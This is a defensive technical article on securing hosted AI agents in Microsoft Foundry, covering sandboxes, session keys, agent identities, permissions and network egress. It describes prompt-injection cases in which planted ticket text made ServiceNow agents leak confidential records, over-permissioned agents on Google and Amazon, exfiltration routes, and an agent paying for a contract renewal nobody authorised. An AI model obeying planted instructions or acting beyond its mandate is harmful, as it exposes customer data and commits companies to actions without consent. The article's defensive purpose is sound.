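A signature on an image proves that the holder of a particular key approved exactly those contents. If the build system signs each image and the deployment process rejects unsigned ones, an attacker who can only write to the registry can't get a replacement image deployed. But a signature doesn't show that the contents are safe, because if the build had installed the poisoned package, the system would have signed the result as usual.

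Minimal base images leave out programs that the agent doesn't need, such as a shell, a package installer and network tools. This gives the scanner fewer packages to report and the team fewer to update. An attacker who gets code running in the container also finds fewer tools there, but this protection is limited for a Python agent because the attacker can use Python itself to open files and network connections.

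When a library's developers announce a flaw, the team has to change the pinned version, rebuild and test the image, and deploy it as a new version of the agent. It must also move all traffic to the new version, because Foundry can split requests between the old and new versions. To know which agents to rebuild, the team needs an up-to-date list of the packages in each image.

An attacker may have used the flaw before the team installed the update. For Semantic Kernel, Microsoft recommends checking the whole period from the deployment of a vulnerable version to the update for signs such as an agent starting command-line programs. If the team finds any, it should replace every credential the agent could use. Foundry keeps a session's files for up to 30 days, so the team should also end old sessions and not carry over files that an attacker may have left.

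### Checks that settings can't express

In return for this work, the customer can put ordinary code between the model and its tools. Microsoft's sample agent has a function that returns the time in a given city, with a comment that prompt agents can't run such custom logic. At the support desk, a more useful function would handle every refund the model requests. It would look up the charge, confirm that the customer who sent the ticket had paid it, compare the amount with 100 dollars and check that the company hadn't already refunded it.

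Code in a hosted agent can also use facts that the payment system doesn't have, such as what the agent has read. For example, it can disable the refund tool for the rest of a task once the agent has opened an attachment from outside the company. It can also apply one rule across several tools, such as refusing a refund if the agent changed the customer's bank details earlier in the same task.

The developer can test such rules by replacing the model with a short program that always requests a $10,000 refund. If the payment goes through, the check is faulty. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive a ticket is, so this one test shows more about the limit than sending hundreds of differently worded tickets to a prompt-configured agent.

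The code that checks refunds can still be wrong. If it only limits each refund to 100 dollars, 20 refunds of 90 dollars pass the check and cost the company 1,800 dollars. A daily limit per customer would stop this, but only if the program keeps the running total in a database that all sessions share. Microsoft's sample handler keeps its sessions in memory and comes with a warning that a restart erases them. Foundry runs each session separately and shuts down its container after 15 idle minutes, so a total kept in memory would start from zero in every new session and after every shutdown.

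A check inside the agent can stop a misled model, but not an attacker who can run code in the same container. By exploiting a flaw like those in Semantic Kernel, the attacker could skip the refund function and call the payment system directly with the agent's credentials. The company should therefore keep the 100-dollar cap in the payment system even if the agent's code also enforces it.

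## Isolation between sessions and from the host

An attacker who runs code inside an agent may try to reach other users' files or the host machine. Whether they succeed depends on what the agent's program shares with other sessions and the host.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

The operating system gives each running program, or process, its own memory, but processes under the same user account normally see the same files and use the same network. Caldova, a sample agent Microsoft published that is built around a fictional drug recall, runs its tools in a separate process. This keeps the tools' libraries from clashing with the agent's and lets the agent give up on a tool that takes too long. A separate process alone wouldn't stop hostile code in a tool from reading the agent's files.

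A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, creates this view through a feature called namespaces. All containers on a machine use the same kernel, and a program calls it whenever it opens a file or a network connection. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a program in one container take over the machine and every other container on it.

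A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on emulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among the virtual ones, and the processor helps keep their memory separate. According to Microsoft's *modern apps* blog page, an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw in a virtual machine gains control of only that machine. To reach other virtual machines, the attacker would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the emulated hardware.

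| Kind of isolation | What each one has to itself | What it shares with its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Memory | Files, network, kernel, physical machine |
| Container | Memory and its own view of files, network and processes | Kernel, physical machine |
| Virtual machine | All of the above and a kernel | Hypervisor, physical machine |

Ordinary virtual machines can take minutes to start, so users tend to share them. A microVM is a slimmed-down virtual machine that starts in under a second, so it is practical to give every user or task its own. InfoQ's *Run Untrusted AI Agent Code Safely with Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* (2026) reports that companies often used to build their own isolation from restricted containers or dedicated clusters, and then had to maintain it.

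### Two customers in one container

Microsoft's *Introducing the new hosted agents in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) uses an example to explain the danger of sharing a container. Two customers, A and B, call the same agent, which writes files, runs code and uses credentials, and both calls reach the same container.

Web applications can serve many users from one container because developers wrote the code that runs there, and that code controls whose data each request can access. But when an agent runs a script that its model has just written, nobody has checked which files the script opens.

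Two employees at the support desk might ask the agent to compare billing files at the same time. If both tasks save their data as `billing.csv` in the same folder, the second overwrites the first, and the agent works out a refund from the wrong customer's charges, even with no attacker involved. An attacker's ticket in the second task could lead the agent to write a script that copies everything in the folder, including the first customer's records. The script could also alter the agent's program for everyone who used the container afterwards. Blocking suspicious packages wouldn't prevent this, because code can steal keys using only Python's standard library, as InfoQ points out.

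Foundry's first version of hosted agents ran each agent in one or more identical containers, called replicas. Customers could set the minimum and maximum number of replicas, but both defaulted to one, so by default a single container served everyone who used the agent. Adding replicas would have spread the load without giving each user a separate container.

On April 22, 2026, Microsoft replaced this design with one virtual machine for each session. Microsoft's *Migrate hosted agents to the refreshed public preview* explains that customers no longer manage replicas, because the platform starts a machine when a request arrives. Microsoft didn't move existing agents to the new system, so teams had to redeploy them. Support for the old system ended on May 22.

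The machines come from Azure Container Apps Sandboxes, a service that Microsoft also sells separately and made generally available in November 2026. GitHub Copilot's cloud sandboxes run on the same system. Heavy use gives Microsoft a strong reason to find and fix flaws, but a flaw in the hypervisor, which Foundry customers can't inspect, could affect all these products at once.

A session is one piece of work, such as one user's chat. If an employee handles 30 tickets in one chat, all 30 can share a sandbox, and a script planted through the third ticket could read files left from the first two. Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* states that a call without a session ID normally gets a new sandbox. Sending each ticket in its own call without a session ID therefore isolates tickets better than handling them all in one chat.

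### How much each form depends on a sandbox

A prompt-configured agent with three ordinary tools runs no code supplied by the customer or written by the model. The provider's harness handles many customers' conversations and has to fetch the right history for each request. Customers can't check how well it does this, though their own programming mistakes won't break it.

An agent with a code tool needs a sandbox. Microsoft says that if a Foundry agent uses the Code Interpreter tool in two conversations at once, the service creates two separate sessions. The Copilot harness likewise gives each conversation its own workspace.

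Agents in the same workflow run are not isolated from one another, because a workflow is designed to pass variables, and often a whole conversation, between them, but separate runs must still be isolated. In Caldova, four agents work in a fixed order and pass on everything they find. The program builds a new workflow for each request because Microsoft warns that one process may serve several users at once. If the support router reused one workflow for two tickets, the second ticket's category could overwrite the first ticket's category in `Local.Triage` and send the first ticket down the wrong branch.

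Foundry customers who move their workflow files into their own programs have to prevent such mix-ups themselves. Deploying the workflow as a hosted agent gives each session its own machine, but if the agents' code also runs on that machine, code started by one agent can read another agent's files. A team that wants to isolate the ticket-reading agent has to deploy it as a separate hosted agent.

In a hosted agent, the harness, the libraries and any code the model writes usually run together in the sandbox. If an attacker exploits a library flaw like those in LangChain or Semantic Kernel, the sandbox keeps them away from other users' sessions. It helps much less against a fault in the container image, such as the poisoned release of Agent Framework, because every session starts from the same image.

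### Files that survive a pause

Foundry removes a session's machine after 15 minutes of inactivity but saves the agent's home folder and any uploaded files. The next request starts a new machine and restores them. An employee can ask the agent on Monday to compare a year of invoices, then continue on Thursday with the half-finished spreadsheet.

A planted file carries over to the new machine in the same way. If a ticket on Monday leads the agent to save a false refund approval in its notes, the agent can still read that approval on Thursday, even though the first machine and any program the attacker started on it are gone. The file can also contain code. Many programs read settings or scripts from the home folder when they start, so the attacker's code could run again on the new machine.

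To prevent this, a team can delete each session when its task ends and start the next task in a new one. For agents that use the Responses protocol, this doesn't erase the conversation, because Foundry stores messages and tool results outside the sandbox. An employee who continues the old conversation in a new session sends the ticket's text back to the model, so the next task also needs a new conversation. Foundry's long-term memory feature, which was in preview in April, is designed to carry information between sessions. A false note saved there could reach a session that never opened the ticket.

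Old sessions also complicate security updates. Microsoft binds each session to one version of the agent when the session begins, so a session that started before an update may resume with the vulnerable libraries at any time in its 30-day life, even though new sessions use the repaired version.

Companies that use the sandbox service directly face an additional risk from snapshots. According to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*, a snapshot can save a sandbox's memory as well as its disk, and customers can start many copies from it. If an attacker's program is running when the company takes the snapshot, it will be running in every copy. It is safer to take template snapshots before the sandbox has read anything from outside.

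### When a session has the wrong key

Separate machines protect users only if the platform connects each user to the right one. Foundry does this with an isolation key, a piece of text attached to every session. A caller can see and use only the sessions whose key matches the one in the caller's request.

By default, Foundry derives the key from the caller's account in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system. This works well when employees call the agent directly. But a company's chat window often relies on a server that calls the agent for all employees through a single account. Foundry then gives all the sessions the same key, so the server has to keep track of which session belongs to whom.

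The company can instead have its server send a key for each employee in a request header. Microsoft warns that the platform doesn't check this key, and that it only separates sessions and doesn't prove who someone is. If the server copies the key from a field that the employee's browser sends, an employee can enter a colleague's key. Microsoft's sample code uses the key `user-123`, and a developer who forgot to replace it would give every employee the same key.

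With the wrong key, an employee could list a colleague's sessions, download the files or continue the colleague's task, even though the hypervisor would still keep the virtual machines separate. An outsider couldn't use the key alone, because Foundry still requires a valid sign-in from the server. The mistake mainly exposes the company's users to one another. If the support desk served customers of several companies, the mistake could expose one company's records to another.

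The server should derive the key from the employee's verified sign-in and use a different one for each person. It should also check whether that person may use the session they ask for. Developers can test this by signing in as one test user and requesting another's session, which the server should refuse.

### What the host handles for the sandbox

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes isolation tests for a system that measures how well small coding agents repair software. The system runs each job in a container because the job executes commands that a model wrote. The tests treated the agent's code as an attacker that might try to read files on the host, reach the network, use up the machine's resources or forge its own test result. AI agents built the system and wrote scripted attacks against it, and other AI agents then looked for flaws that the scripts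 had missed.

| Version | Scripted attacks blocked | Serious flaws that reviewers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 of 52 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 of 60 | 4 |
| 3 | 98 of 98 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | All, up to 191 | 0 |
| 7 | 200 of 200 | 0 |

No attack in any version escaped the container's namespaces or gained extra privileges. All nine serious flaws came through things the host shared with the container. In some, a program on the host did something harmful with files the agent had written. Others let a job use up the host's disk space or file capacity. In the last, the jobs' shared model server could fetch web addresses for a job that had no network access of its own. Nguyen concludes that passing the scripted tests "proved little", since the first three versions passed all their tests and still had serious flaws.

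The reviewers didn't try attacks on the kernel, so the results don't measure how well a container withstands them. The final version may still have flaws, and Nguyen limits the claim to the attacks tested. Virtual machines wouldn't have fixed all nine flaws. A fixed-size virtual disk would have stopped a job from using up the host's disk space, but a host program that mishandles a dangerous file will mishandle it whether it came from a container or a virtual machine.

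Foundry customers should look for similar weak points in their own programs. Suppose the accounts department has a program that downloads the agent's spreadsheets every night and merges them. If an attacker has used a ticket to hijack one of the sessions, the program will open a file that the attacker helped write, outside the sandbox and perhaps with access to the company's books. The program should treat these files as untrusted, like email attachments from strangers.

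Shared storage can connect sandboxes that are otherwise separate. In Microsoft's sandbox service, one kind of storage volume can attach to many sandboxes at once. Microsoft intends it for large datasets that the sandboxes mostly read. If they can also write to it, one hijacked sandbox can plant a file that all the others can open.

Sessions also share limited capacity. During the hosted agents preview, Microsoft limited a subscription to 50 active sessions per region by default, though customers could ask for more. If each ticket opens a session that stays active until it has been idle for 15 minutes, someone who sends 50 tickets in quick succession could keep the agent from handling anyone else's. Limiting the number of tickets per sender would make this harder.

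### Actions the sandbox can't stop

A sandbox restricts what code can do on its own machine, but tools act on systems elsewhere. Even the most secure virtual machine would not have stopped Tenable's travel agent from giving away the holiday, because the agent changed the price through a tool it was allowed to use.

Code in the sandbox can use any credentials it finds there and contact any address the network rules permit. A hijacked session can't open the files in another employee's session, but it can read the records of every customer that employee is helping if the agent's database account has access to them.

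Tools can also carry an attack from one session to another. If a hijacked agent writes a false note into a customer's record, every later session that looks up the customer will read it. Deleting the session and its files doesn't remove the note, so after an attack the company also has to check the records that the agent could change.

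## Whose permissions the agent uses

When an agent looks up a customer, the database checks the permissions of the account attached to the request. The request usually contains nothing about the ticket that prompted it, and often nothing about the employee who asked. The choice of account therefore limits what a misled agent can do and determines whether employees can use the agent to reach data they can't access with their own logins.

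### Four arrangements at the support desk

Suppose a support trainee can read the records of her assigned customers but cannot issue refunds. The head of support, who built the agent, can read every customer's record, search the staff files and refund any amount.

The agent may use the **maker's stored credentials**. The head of support signs in once while connecting the tools, and the tools then use that sign-in for everybody. Microsoft's Defender researchers point out that every user of such an agent inherits the maker's permissions. The trainee can ask for any customer's record, and the database will return it as if the head of support had asked. The tools still limit her access, so she can't get at the staff files unless the agent has a tool that searches them. But if the head of support later gains access to more records, the agent does too, even though nobody has changed it.

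A **shared project account** serves all the agents in one project, so it needs every permission that any of them needs. If the project also contains a payroll agent, the account can read salaries. The trainee can't get them by asking the support agent, which has no payroll tool, but an attacker who ran code inside the support agent could fetch them. Microsoft tells customers to treat the shared identity as having "a broader blast radius", meaning that one hijacked agent can do more damage.

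An **agent identity** is an account that belongs to one agent. The company can let the support agent look up customers and issue refunds without giving it access to the payroll. However, the trainee can still get any customer's record and a refund through the agent, because the agent's account is allowed to look up customers and issue refunds.

With **on-behalf-of access**, the agent acts with the permissions of the person it serves. The trainee signs in, and the platform exchanges proof of her sign-in for a token (a temporary digital pass) that identifies both her and the agent. The database then returns only her own customers' records, and the payment system rejects the refund. According to Microsoft, the agent can reach only what the user is authorised to use and has consented to share. If the consent covers only reading records, the agent can't change them, even for the head of support.

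| Arrangement | Account attached to the request | What the trainee can obtain | Permissions a planted ticket can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's stored credentials | Head of support | Anything the tools can do with that account | The head of support's |
| Shared project account | The project | Anything the tools can do with that account | The project's |
| Agent identity | The support agent | Any customer's record, and refunds | The support agent's |
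| On-behalf-of access | The trainee, with the agent named | Her own customers' records, no refunds | Those of whoever asks the agent to read the ticket |

### The confused deputy

An agent that uses its own account to issue a refund on the trainee's behalf is a confused deputy, because it lets her do something she isn't authorized to do. The payment system correctly allows the refund, since the agent's account has the right to issue it. The agent should have checked whether the trainee had that right too, but telling it to do so in its prompt is as weak a safeguard as the prompt's 100-dollar limit.

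On-behalf-of access solves this problem for people who talk to the agent, because the agent has no permissions beyond their own. The problem remains when the agent reads text written by someone else. If an outsider plants instructions in a ticket, the agent can misuse the permissions of whoever opens it. The head of support has far more permissions than the trainee, so an attacker would write a ticket that sounds serious enough to reach a manager.

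An agent identity with few permissions is safer in this respect because its limits stay the same whoever opens the ticket. The company can get much of the benefit of both approaches by using on-behalf-of access with narrow consent. The trainee's rights then limit what she can ask for, and the consent limits what a planted ticket can do when a manager opens it.

### How each form gets its permissions

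In a prompt-configured agent, a setting for each tool determines whose permissions the agent uses. Microsoft's *Foundry Agent Service is GA* (2026) lists four ways to connect an agent to an MCP server: a key, the agent's identity, the project's account, and a sign-in by the user, who lets the agent use their access to the tool's server. A key's permissions depend on who created it. Microsoft's sample for GitHub stores a personal access token, which carries the permissions of the developer who made it. Any user of the finished agent could then use that developer's access, much as with stored credentials in Copilot Studio.

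An agent that uses its maker's credentials can expose private data without any attack. Suppose the head of support connects her own mailbox so that the agent can find past emails with customers, then shares the agent with her team. A trainee asks whether there is anything about job cuts, and the agent searches the mailbox and summarises a confidential message from the personnel department. Restricting who may use the agent would reduce the number of people who could do this, but everyone still allowed to use it would have access to the mailbox.

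For Copilot Studio, Microsoft recommends replacing the maker's credentials with the user's own or with a system account.

A workflow can pass a request from an agent with few permissions to one with many. In the support router, the triage agent needs only permission to read the ticket, while the billing agent can issue refunds. The trainee can't issue a refund herself, but she can start the workflow with a request about a double charge. The triage agent labels it "Billing", and the billing agent issues the refund under its own account. Anyone who can start the workflow can in effect use the permissions of the most powerful agent on any branch they can reach.

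To prevent this, the workflow has to pass the trainee's verified sign-in to the refund step, where the payment system can check it. A name in a workflow variable isn't enough, because an agent may have written that variable. When a ticket arrives by email at night, there is no employee sign-in to pass on. According to Microsoft's launch post for the new hosted agents, on-behalf-of access works when a user calls the agent through an application such as Teams, while background work uses the agent's own account.

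A hosted agent's code can request tokens itself. For a prompt-configured agent, Microsoft handles the whole token exchange, and the model can only call the tools on its list. In Microsoft's sample for hosted agents, the program passes a service's name to a function and gets back a token for that service. If the program passed another service's name, the function would request a token for that service instead.

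The tool list therefore doesn't limit an attacker who can run code in a hosted agent. Suppose a feature needed a folder of contracts, so a developer gave the agent's account access to it, and the team later dropped the feature. No tool opens the folder any more, so the model can't reach it, but a malicious library in the container can until somebody removes the permission.

On-behalf-of access can also be harder to set up for hosted agents. On Microsoft's support site, a developer described a connection that asked the user for consent on every call. The hosted agent received a consent link instead of a token, and the developer found no documented way to show that link in the chat, as prompt agents do. Developers who run into such problems may use the agent's own account instead, which removes the check on the user's permissions.

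### From shared accounts to agent identities in Foundry

In May 2025, *Securely Build and Manage Agents in Azure AI Foundry* (fosteramanda, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announced that every agent created in Foundry or Copilot Studio would automatically get a unique identity. But according to the documentation for the first version of hosted agents, a hosted agent ran with its project's managed identity until a developer published it. Microsoft creates this account for the project, and all the project's unpublished hosted agents shared it.

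Foundry also used this account to fetch container images, so each agent had permission to download images from the registry while it ran. An attacker who hijacked one agent could have copied the code of the others. Publishing an agent gave it a separate account, but the team then had to grant all its permissions again.

Since the April 2026 refresh, every hosted agent gets its own identity at deployment. The project's account now does only background work, such as fetching images. Teams no longer have to reassign permissions when they publish an agent, which removes one point where they might hastily grant too many.

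Most prompt agents now have their own identities too. Microsoft's *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience* states that new agents get one by default. Older unpublished agents still use a shared project identity, and customers can't upgrade them in place. They have to create a new agent from the same definition and grant its permissions again. They should then remove the old permissions from the shared identity, because any older agents left in the project can still use them.

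The guide doesn't cover workflows separately, but the agents inside a workflow are usually prompt agents, so the same rule should apply to them. Now that Foundry's workflow product has closed, a customer's own program runs the workflow file. That program also needs an account, and if it runs as a hosted agent, it has its own identity.

Some of an agent's tools may not use the agent's own identity. Microsoft lists only MCP servers and connections to other agents as supporting agent identities, and says that other tools may use keys or a user's sign-in. In May 2026 SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that even tools set to "Agent Identity" could use either the shared or the individual account, depending on how the agent ran. The surest way to find out which account each tool uses is to call it once and check the log of the system it connects to.

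Foundry's agent identities are accounts in Entra, but unlike ordinary accounts, they have no credentials of their own. The credentials belong to a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. When an agent calls a tool, Foundry signs in as the blueprint and receives a token for that particular agent. Foundry then exchanges this token for a second one that works only with the service behind the tool, such as Azure Storage. The service checks the agent's permissions before it responds.

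Compass Security (2026) found in tests that anyone who obtains a blueprint's credentials can act as every agent made from it. By default, Foundry limits this risk by giving each new agent its own blueprint, which relies on a trust relationship with the project's account instead of a stored password. The risk is greater for a company that makes many agents from one blueprint, or that installs an agent from a supplier whose blueprint stays in the supplier's own Entra directory. In the second case, the supplier holds the credentials, so an attacker who breaks into the supplier can sign in to the customer's systems with whatever permissions the customer approved.

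### Broad default permissions at Google and Amazon

Researchers have found that other hosting platforms gave agents far more access than they needed. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines Agent Engine, the part of Google's Vertex AI platform that runs customers' agents. Unit 42 deployed an agent with a tool that disclosed the credentials of the account the agent ran under. Google had created this account and chosen its permissions.

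With these credentials, the researchers could read all the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project. They could also download Google's private container images and read files about the agent's deployment. These files included the names of other internal storage, but the researchers couldn't open the restricted bucket named in one of them. The account's tokens also covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the account lacked the separate permissions those services require, so the researchers couldn't read anyone's email with it.

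Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses, and recommended that customers replace the default account with their own account that has only the necessary permissions. It also confirmed that the default account couldn't alter the images that other customers' agents run on. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an incident entry from March 31, describes this research, not a theft from a customer, despite the word "exploited" in its title.

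Unit 42 wrote the malicious agent itself, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could do the same just by planting a sentence for an agent to read. The attacker would need an agent that can run code or send requests the attacker chooses, or would have to persuade a developer to deploy a ready-made agent containing a tool that can. The security company XM Cyber reported a related weakness that let someone with minimal permissions in a Vertex AI project take over Google's more powerful service accounts. Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

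Unit 42 found a similar problem in the starter toolkit for Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advertises that with this toolkit one command "creates everything you need", including a role that sets the agent's permissions. The automatically created role applied to the customer's whole cloud account instead of to the one agent. An attacker who controlled an agent with this role could:

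- download any container image in the account, including those of programs unrelated to agents;
- read or change the stored memory of every other agent;
- run code in any of the account's code interpreters, some of which might have greater permissions;
- call any other agent.

Reading another agent's memory required its identifier, which is hard to guess. But the researchers found it in the agent's container image, which the role let them download. Permissions that look tolerable individually can therefore be dangerous in combination.

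Unit 42 reported this in November 2025. AWS told the researchers that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation that they are meant for development and testing. Unit 42 doesn't mention any change to the roles. The warning helps teams that reread the documentation before launch, but a test agent that people find useful can easily stay in use with its original role.

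Foundry starts from narrower permissions. According to Microsoft's permissions guide, a hosted agent can use core functions of its own project, such as calling the model, but needs explicit permission for anything else, such as a storage account or database. However, the documentation for the April preview says Microsoft's deployment tool automatically gave each agent a role covering the whole Foundry account, which can contain several projects. According to the permissions guide, the role's permissions include creating agents and new versions of them, so a hijacked support agent with the role could probably have changed the company's other agents. The guide now says the standard case needs no explicit role, so teams that deployed in the spring should check whether they can remove it.

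### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work even if nobody has put them in a workflow. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company AppOmni had used this feature to carry out an attack in a test system.

The researcher, Aaron Costello, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One agent read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello then created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. This user submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new ticket, and to ask other agents for help if necessary.

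When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the planted instruction. It couldn't change records, so the platform found the second agent and gave it the job. Both agents worked with the administrator's permissions, because Now Assist agents normally use the permissions of whoever starts the interaction. The confidential text ended up in the user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, the agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed out the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

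ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that this "isn't a bug in the AI" and blamed the default settings. By default, agents on the same chat channel belong to one team, every published agent can be discovered by its teammates, and the available language models support this discovery. An administrator can therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one just by publishing both to the same channel.

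The user's and the administrator's permissions were both correct. The attack worked because text from the user, who had few permissions, started an action that ran with the administrator's permissions. Giving the record agent its own account, without the right to assign roles, would have prevented it from making anyone an administrator. But the agent needs to read and change tickets to do its job, so it could still have copied the confidential text.

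AppOmni recommends putting agents into separate teams that each contain only the agents one task requires, so that an agent reading strangers' tickets can't call one that changes records. It also recommends requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email. AppOmni sells a product for monitoring agents, but both measures are settings in ServiceNow.

### Controls on permissions and their limits

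Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its work requires. Microsoft advises granting an agent access to individual resources instead of a whole subscription. The support agent could have permission to read the customer table and request refunds, but not to change customer records. If one agent reads tickets and another issues refunds, each should have its own account, because a shared account would give both agents the same permissions.

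Customers can't rely on the platform to stop them from granting too much. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity in Entra, and Entra blocked only 97. Compass Security classifies six of those it allowed as dangerous. Entra refused one permission to change other applications but allowed another with much the same effect. Agents can also inherit permissions through their blueprint. These don't appear in the agent's own entry, so a reviewer who checks only that entry will underestimate what the agent can do.

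An agent can stay within carefully chosen permissions and still act outside its task, because permissions only define which systems it can use and what it can do in them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It may try to pay for the renewal to keep working. The supplier and the amount are within its permissions, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for such commitments.

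A stolen token is less useful to an attacker if it expires quickly and works only for one task and one service, as OpenAI recommends. A thief who copied the support agent's database token couldn't use it to request refunds, and soon couldn't use it at all. In Compass Security's tests, tokens for agent identities lasted about ten minutes. However, a hijacked agent can do a lot in ten minutes, and it can keep requesting new tokens for as long as the attacker controls it.

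OpenAI notes that tokens other services already hold may stay valid after an agent's task ends, and that withdrawing a credential doesn't stop work already under way. After an attack, the company using the agent has to end the task and withdraw the credentials, then confirm that the affected systems refuse the old tokens.

The refund tool can prevent the trainee's refund by taking the employee's identity from the signed token and checking, before it pays, whether that person may issue refunds. This works even if the agent's own account is powerful, but not if the tool receives only a shared key. It also would not have stopped the attack on ServiceNow, because the administrator was allowed to do everything the agents did, and the check doesn't establish whether the user wanted the action.

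Entra applies conditional access rules when an account requests a token. A company might refuse tokens to an agent that Entra's monitoring has marked as risky, or to all agents of one kind during an attack. Administrators can set these rules for a whole blueprint instead of finding each agent separately. The rules work best against stolen credentials, because a thief often signs in from an unusual place. But an agent that follows a planted instruction runs on its usual machine and requests a token for a service it uses every day, so the request looks normal.

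## Network access and the routes by which data leave

A company can limit where an agent sends the data it has read, even when the sign-in system can't distinguish a hijacked agent from a normal one.

### Three conditions for theft

An attacker can use an injection to steal data only if the agent can read private data, reads text that the attacker can influence, and can send data somewhere the attacker can read it. The Salesforce agents that SalesBleed affected met all three conditions. The support desk has to read strangers' tickets and look up customer records, so much of its protection depends on limiting where it can send data.

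That condition is hard to remove, because the desk exists to answer customers. If the agent sends replies that no employee has read, an attacker can plant an instruction in a ticket and wait for the answer by email, without a link or an image. The data doesn't have to leave the company's systems. In the attack on ServiceNow, the agents copied the confidential text into a ticket that the attacker could open.

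A company should check the conditions for the whole system. In a workflow, one agent may read the ticket, a second fetch the customer's record and a third send an email. Each looks safe by itself, but together they meet all three conditions. The same can happen over a single session if an agent fetches records in the morning and opens a stranger's attachment in the afternoon while the records are still in its files.

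The conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants a refund or a free holiday doesn't need the agent to send any data out.

### The way out in each form

In a prompt-configured agent, data leaves through the tools and through links and images in the answers. If the agent uses another company's MCP server, that company receives whatever the model puts in the tool call. The employee's browser loads the images, so those requests come from the employee's computer and bypass a firewall around the agent. To block them, the employer needs an output filter or a chat window that doesn't load outside images.

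In a workflow, any step with an outside connection can carry data out. A reviewer can find the steps in the file that call a web address or an MCP tool, but has to look up each agent's tools separately. Suppose one step requests a parcel's status from a delivery company, using a parcel number that an agent stored in a variable. A planted instruction could make the agent store a customer's details there instead. The details would go to the delivery company, which limits the damage, but if the variable could also change the domain, they could be sent anywhere on the internet.

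In a hosted agent, any program in the container can open any connection that the network permits, regardless of which tools the model has. The malware in the poisoned release of Agent Framework sent its results to a free web service this way. A prompt-configured agent with a shell, such as one on the Copilot harness, can send data out of its sandbox in the same way.

| Route | Where the traffic starts | Do the agent's network rules stop it? |
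|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The employee's browser | No |
| Email sent through a tool | The mail service | No, if the agent may call the mail service |
| Workflow step that calls a web address | The workflow engine | Yes, if the rules cover the engine and exclude the address |
| Script or library in a container | The container | Yes, unless the rules allow the destination |
| Name lookup | The container | Only if the company also filters lookups |

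### Private networking in Foundry, step by step

Microsoft's *Set up private networking for Foundry Agent Service* describes a three-part arrangement. Each part protects against something different, and a company can easily set up one and assume it has all three.

The first part controls who can reach the agent. The company turns off public access to its Foundry resource and creates a private endpoint, which gives the resource an address inside the company's virtual network. Employees have to connect through that network, for example over a VPN, so someone who steals an employee's password can't use it from just any computer on the internet.

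Microsoft calls private endpoints "inbound constructs" and says that creating one doesn't put an agent's outbound traffic into the customer's network. Microsoft's *Agent Service and network access* adds that the basic setup can have private inbound access, but isolating outbound traffic requires the standard setup.

The second part covers outbound traffic. The company sets aside a subnet, a block of addresses in its network, and Foundry connects the agents to it. Microsoft calls this network injection, which is unrelated to prompt injection. The agents' traffic then follows the company's routes and passes through its firewall, if it has one. The subnet also needs enough addresses for the agents' sessions. According to Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking*, the smallest permitted subnet supports only about 17 hosted sessions at once, and the platform gives no warning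 before addresses run out.

For the third part, the company supplies its own storage: an Azure Storage account for files, a Cosmos DB database for conversations and an Azure AI Search service for the search index. The company keeps control of the data but also has to protect it. Foundry doesn't create private endpoints for these three services, so an administrator has to add them and turn off public access to each service. Otherwise the database of conversations may still accept connections from the internet even when the agent is private.

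Microsoft recommends checking the setup from a machine inside the network, where each service's name should resolve to a private address and a test agent should run. Some features work less well in this setup. For instance, Code Interpreter can't fetch files from the company's storage account, and the workaround requires code.

The second part works differently for prompt agents and hosted agents. Prompt agents send everything through a data proxy, a component that Microsoft runs separately for each project. Hosted agents also send their tool calls through the proxy, but their own traffic goes out directly through the network interface of the agent's virtual machine. Traffic from a malicious library in a hosted agent would therefore bypass the proxy, and only the subnet's rules could stop it. All prompt agents in a project share one proxy, so a firewall that sorts traffic by source address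 can't distinguish a support agent from a payroll agent in the same project.

Companies that don't want to run their own network can have Microsoft manage one. The managed network can allow all outbound traffic or only traffic to approved destinations, but a company can't switch from the second mode back to the first. It doesn't cover inbound traffic. *Foundry private networking for Azure AI agents* (m5i-work, 2026) reports that when a contributor to Microsoft's deployment tool tested the managed network in June 2026, the agents' traffic went through it, but the Foundry resource itself stayed reachable from the public internet.

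Publishing an agent can reopen a private network to outside requests at one point. Microsoft lets customers offer a network-isolated agent in Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's servers then reach the agent through the customer's firewall and a reverse proxy, a server that accepts outside requests and passes on the permitted ones. The proxy needs as much care as any other internet-facing server.

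### How support for hosted agents changed during 2026

On March 16, Microsoft announced private networking with "no public egress" for Foundry agents and extended it to MCP servers and search indexes. Hosted agents were still in their first preview, and customers couldn't create them in network-isolated resources. The new preview in April changed this. Neowin's *Microsoft launches hosted agents in Foundry with secure sandboxes* lists routing outbound traffic through the customer's network among the preview's features.

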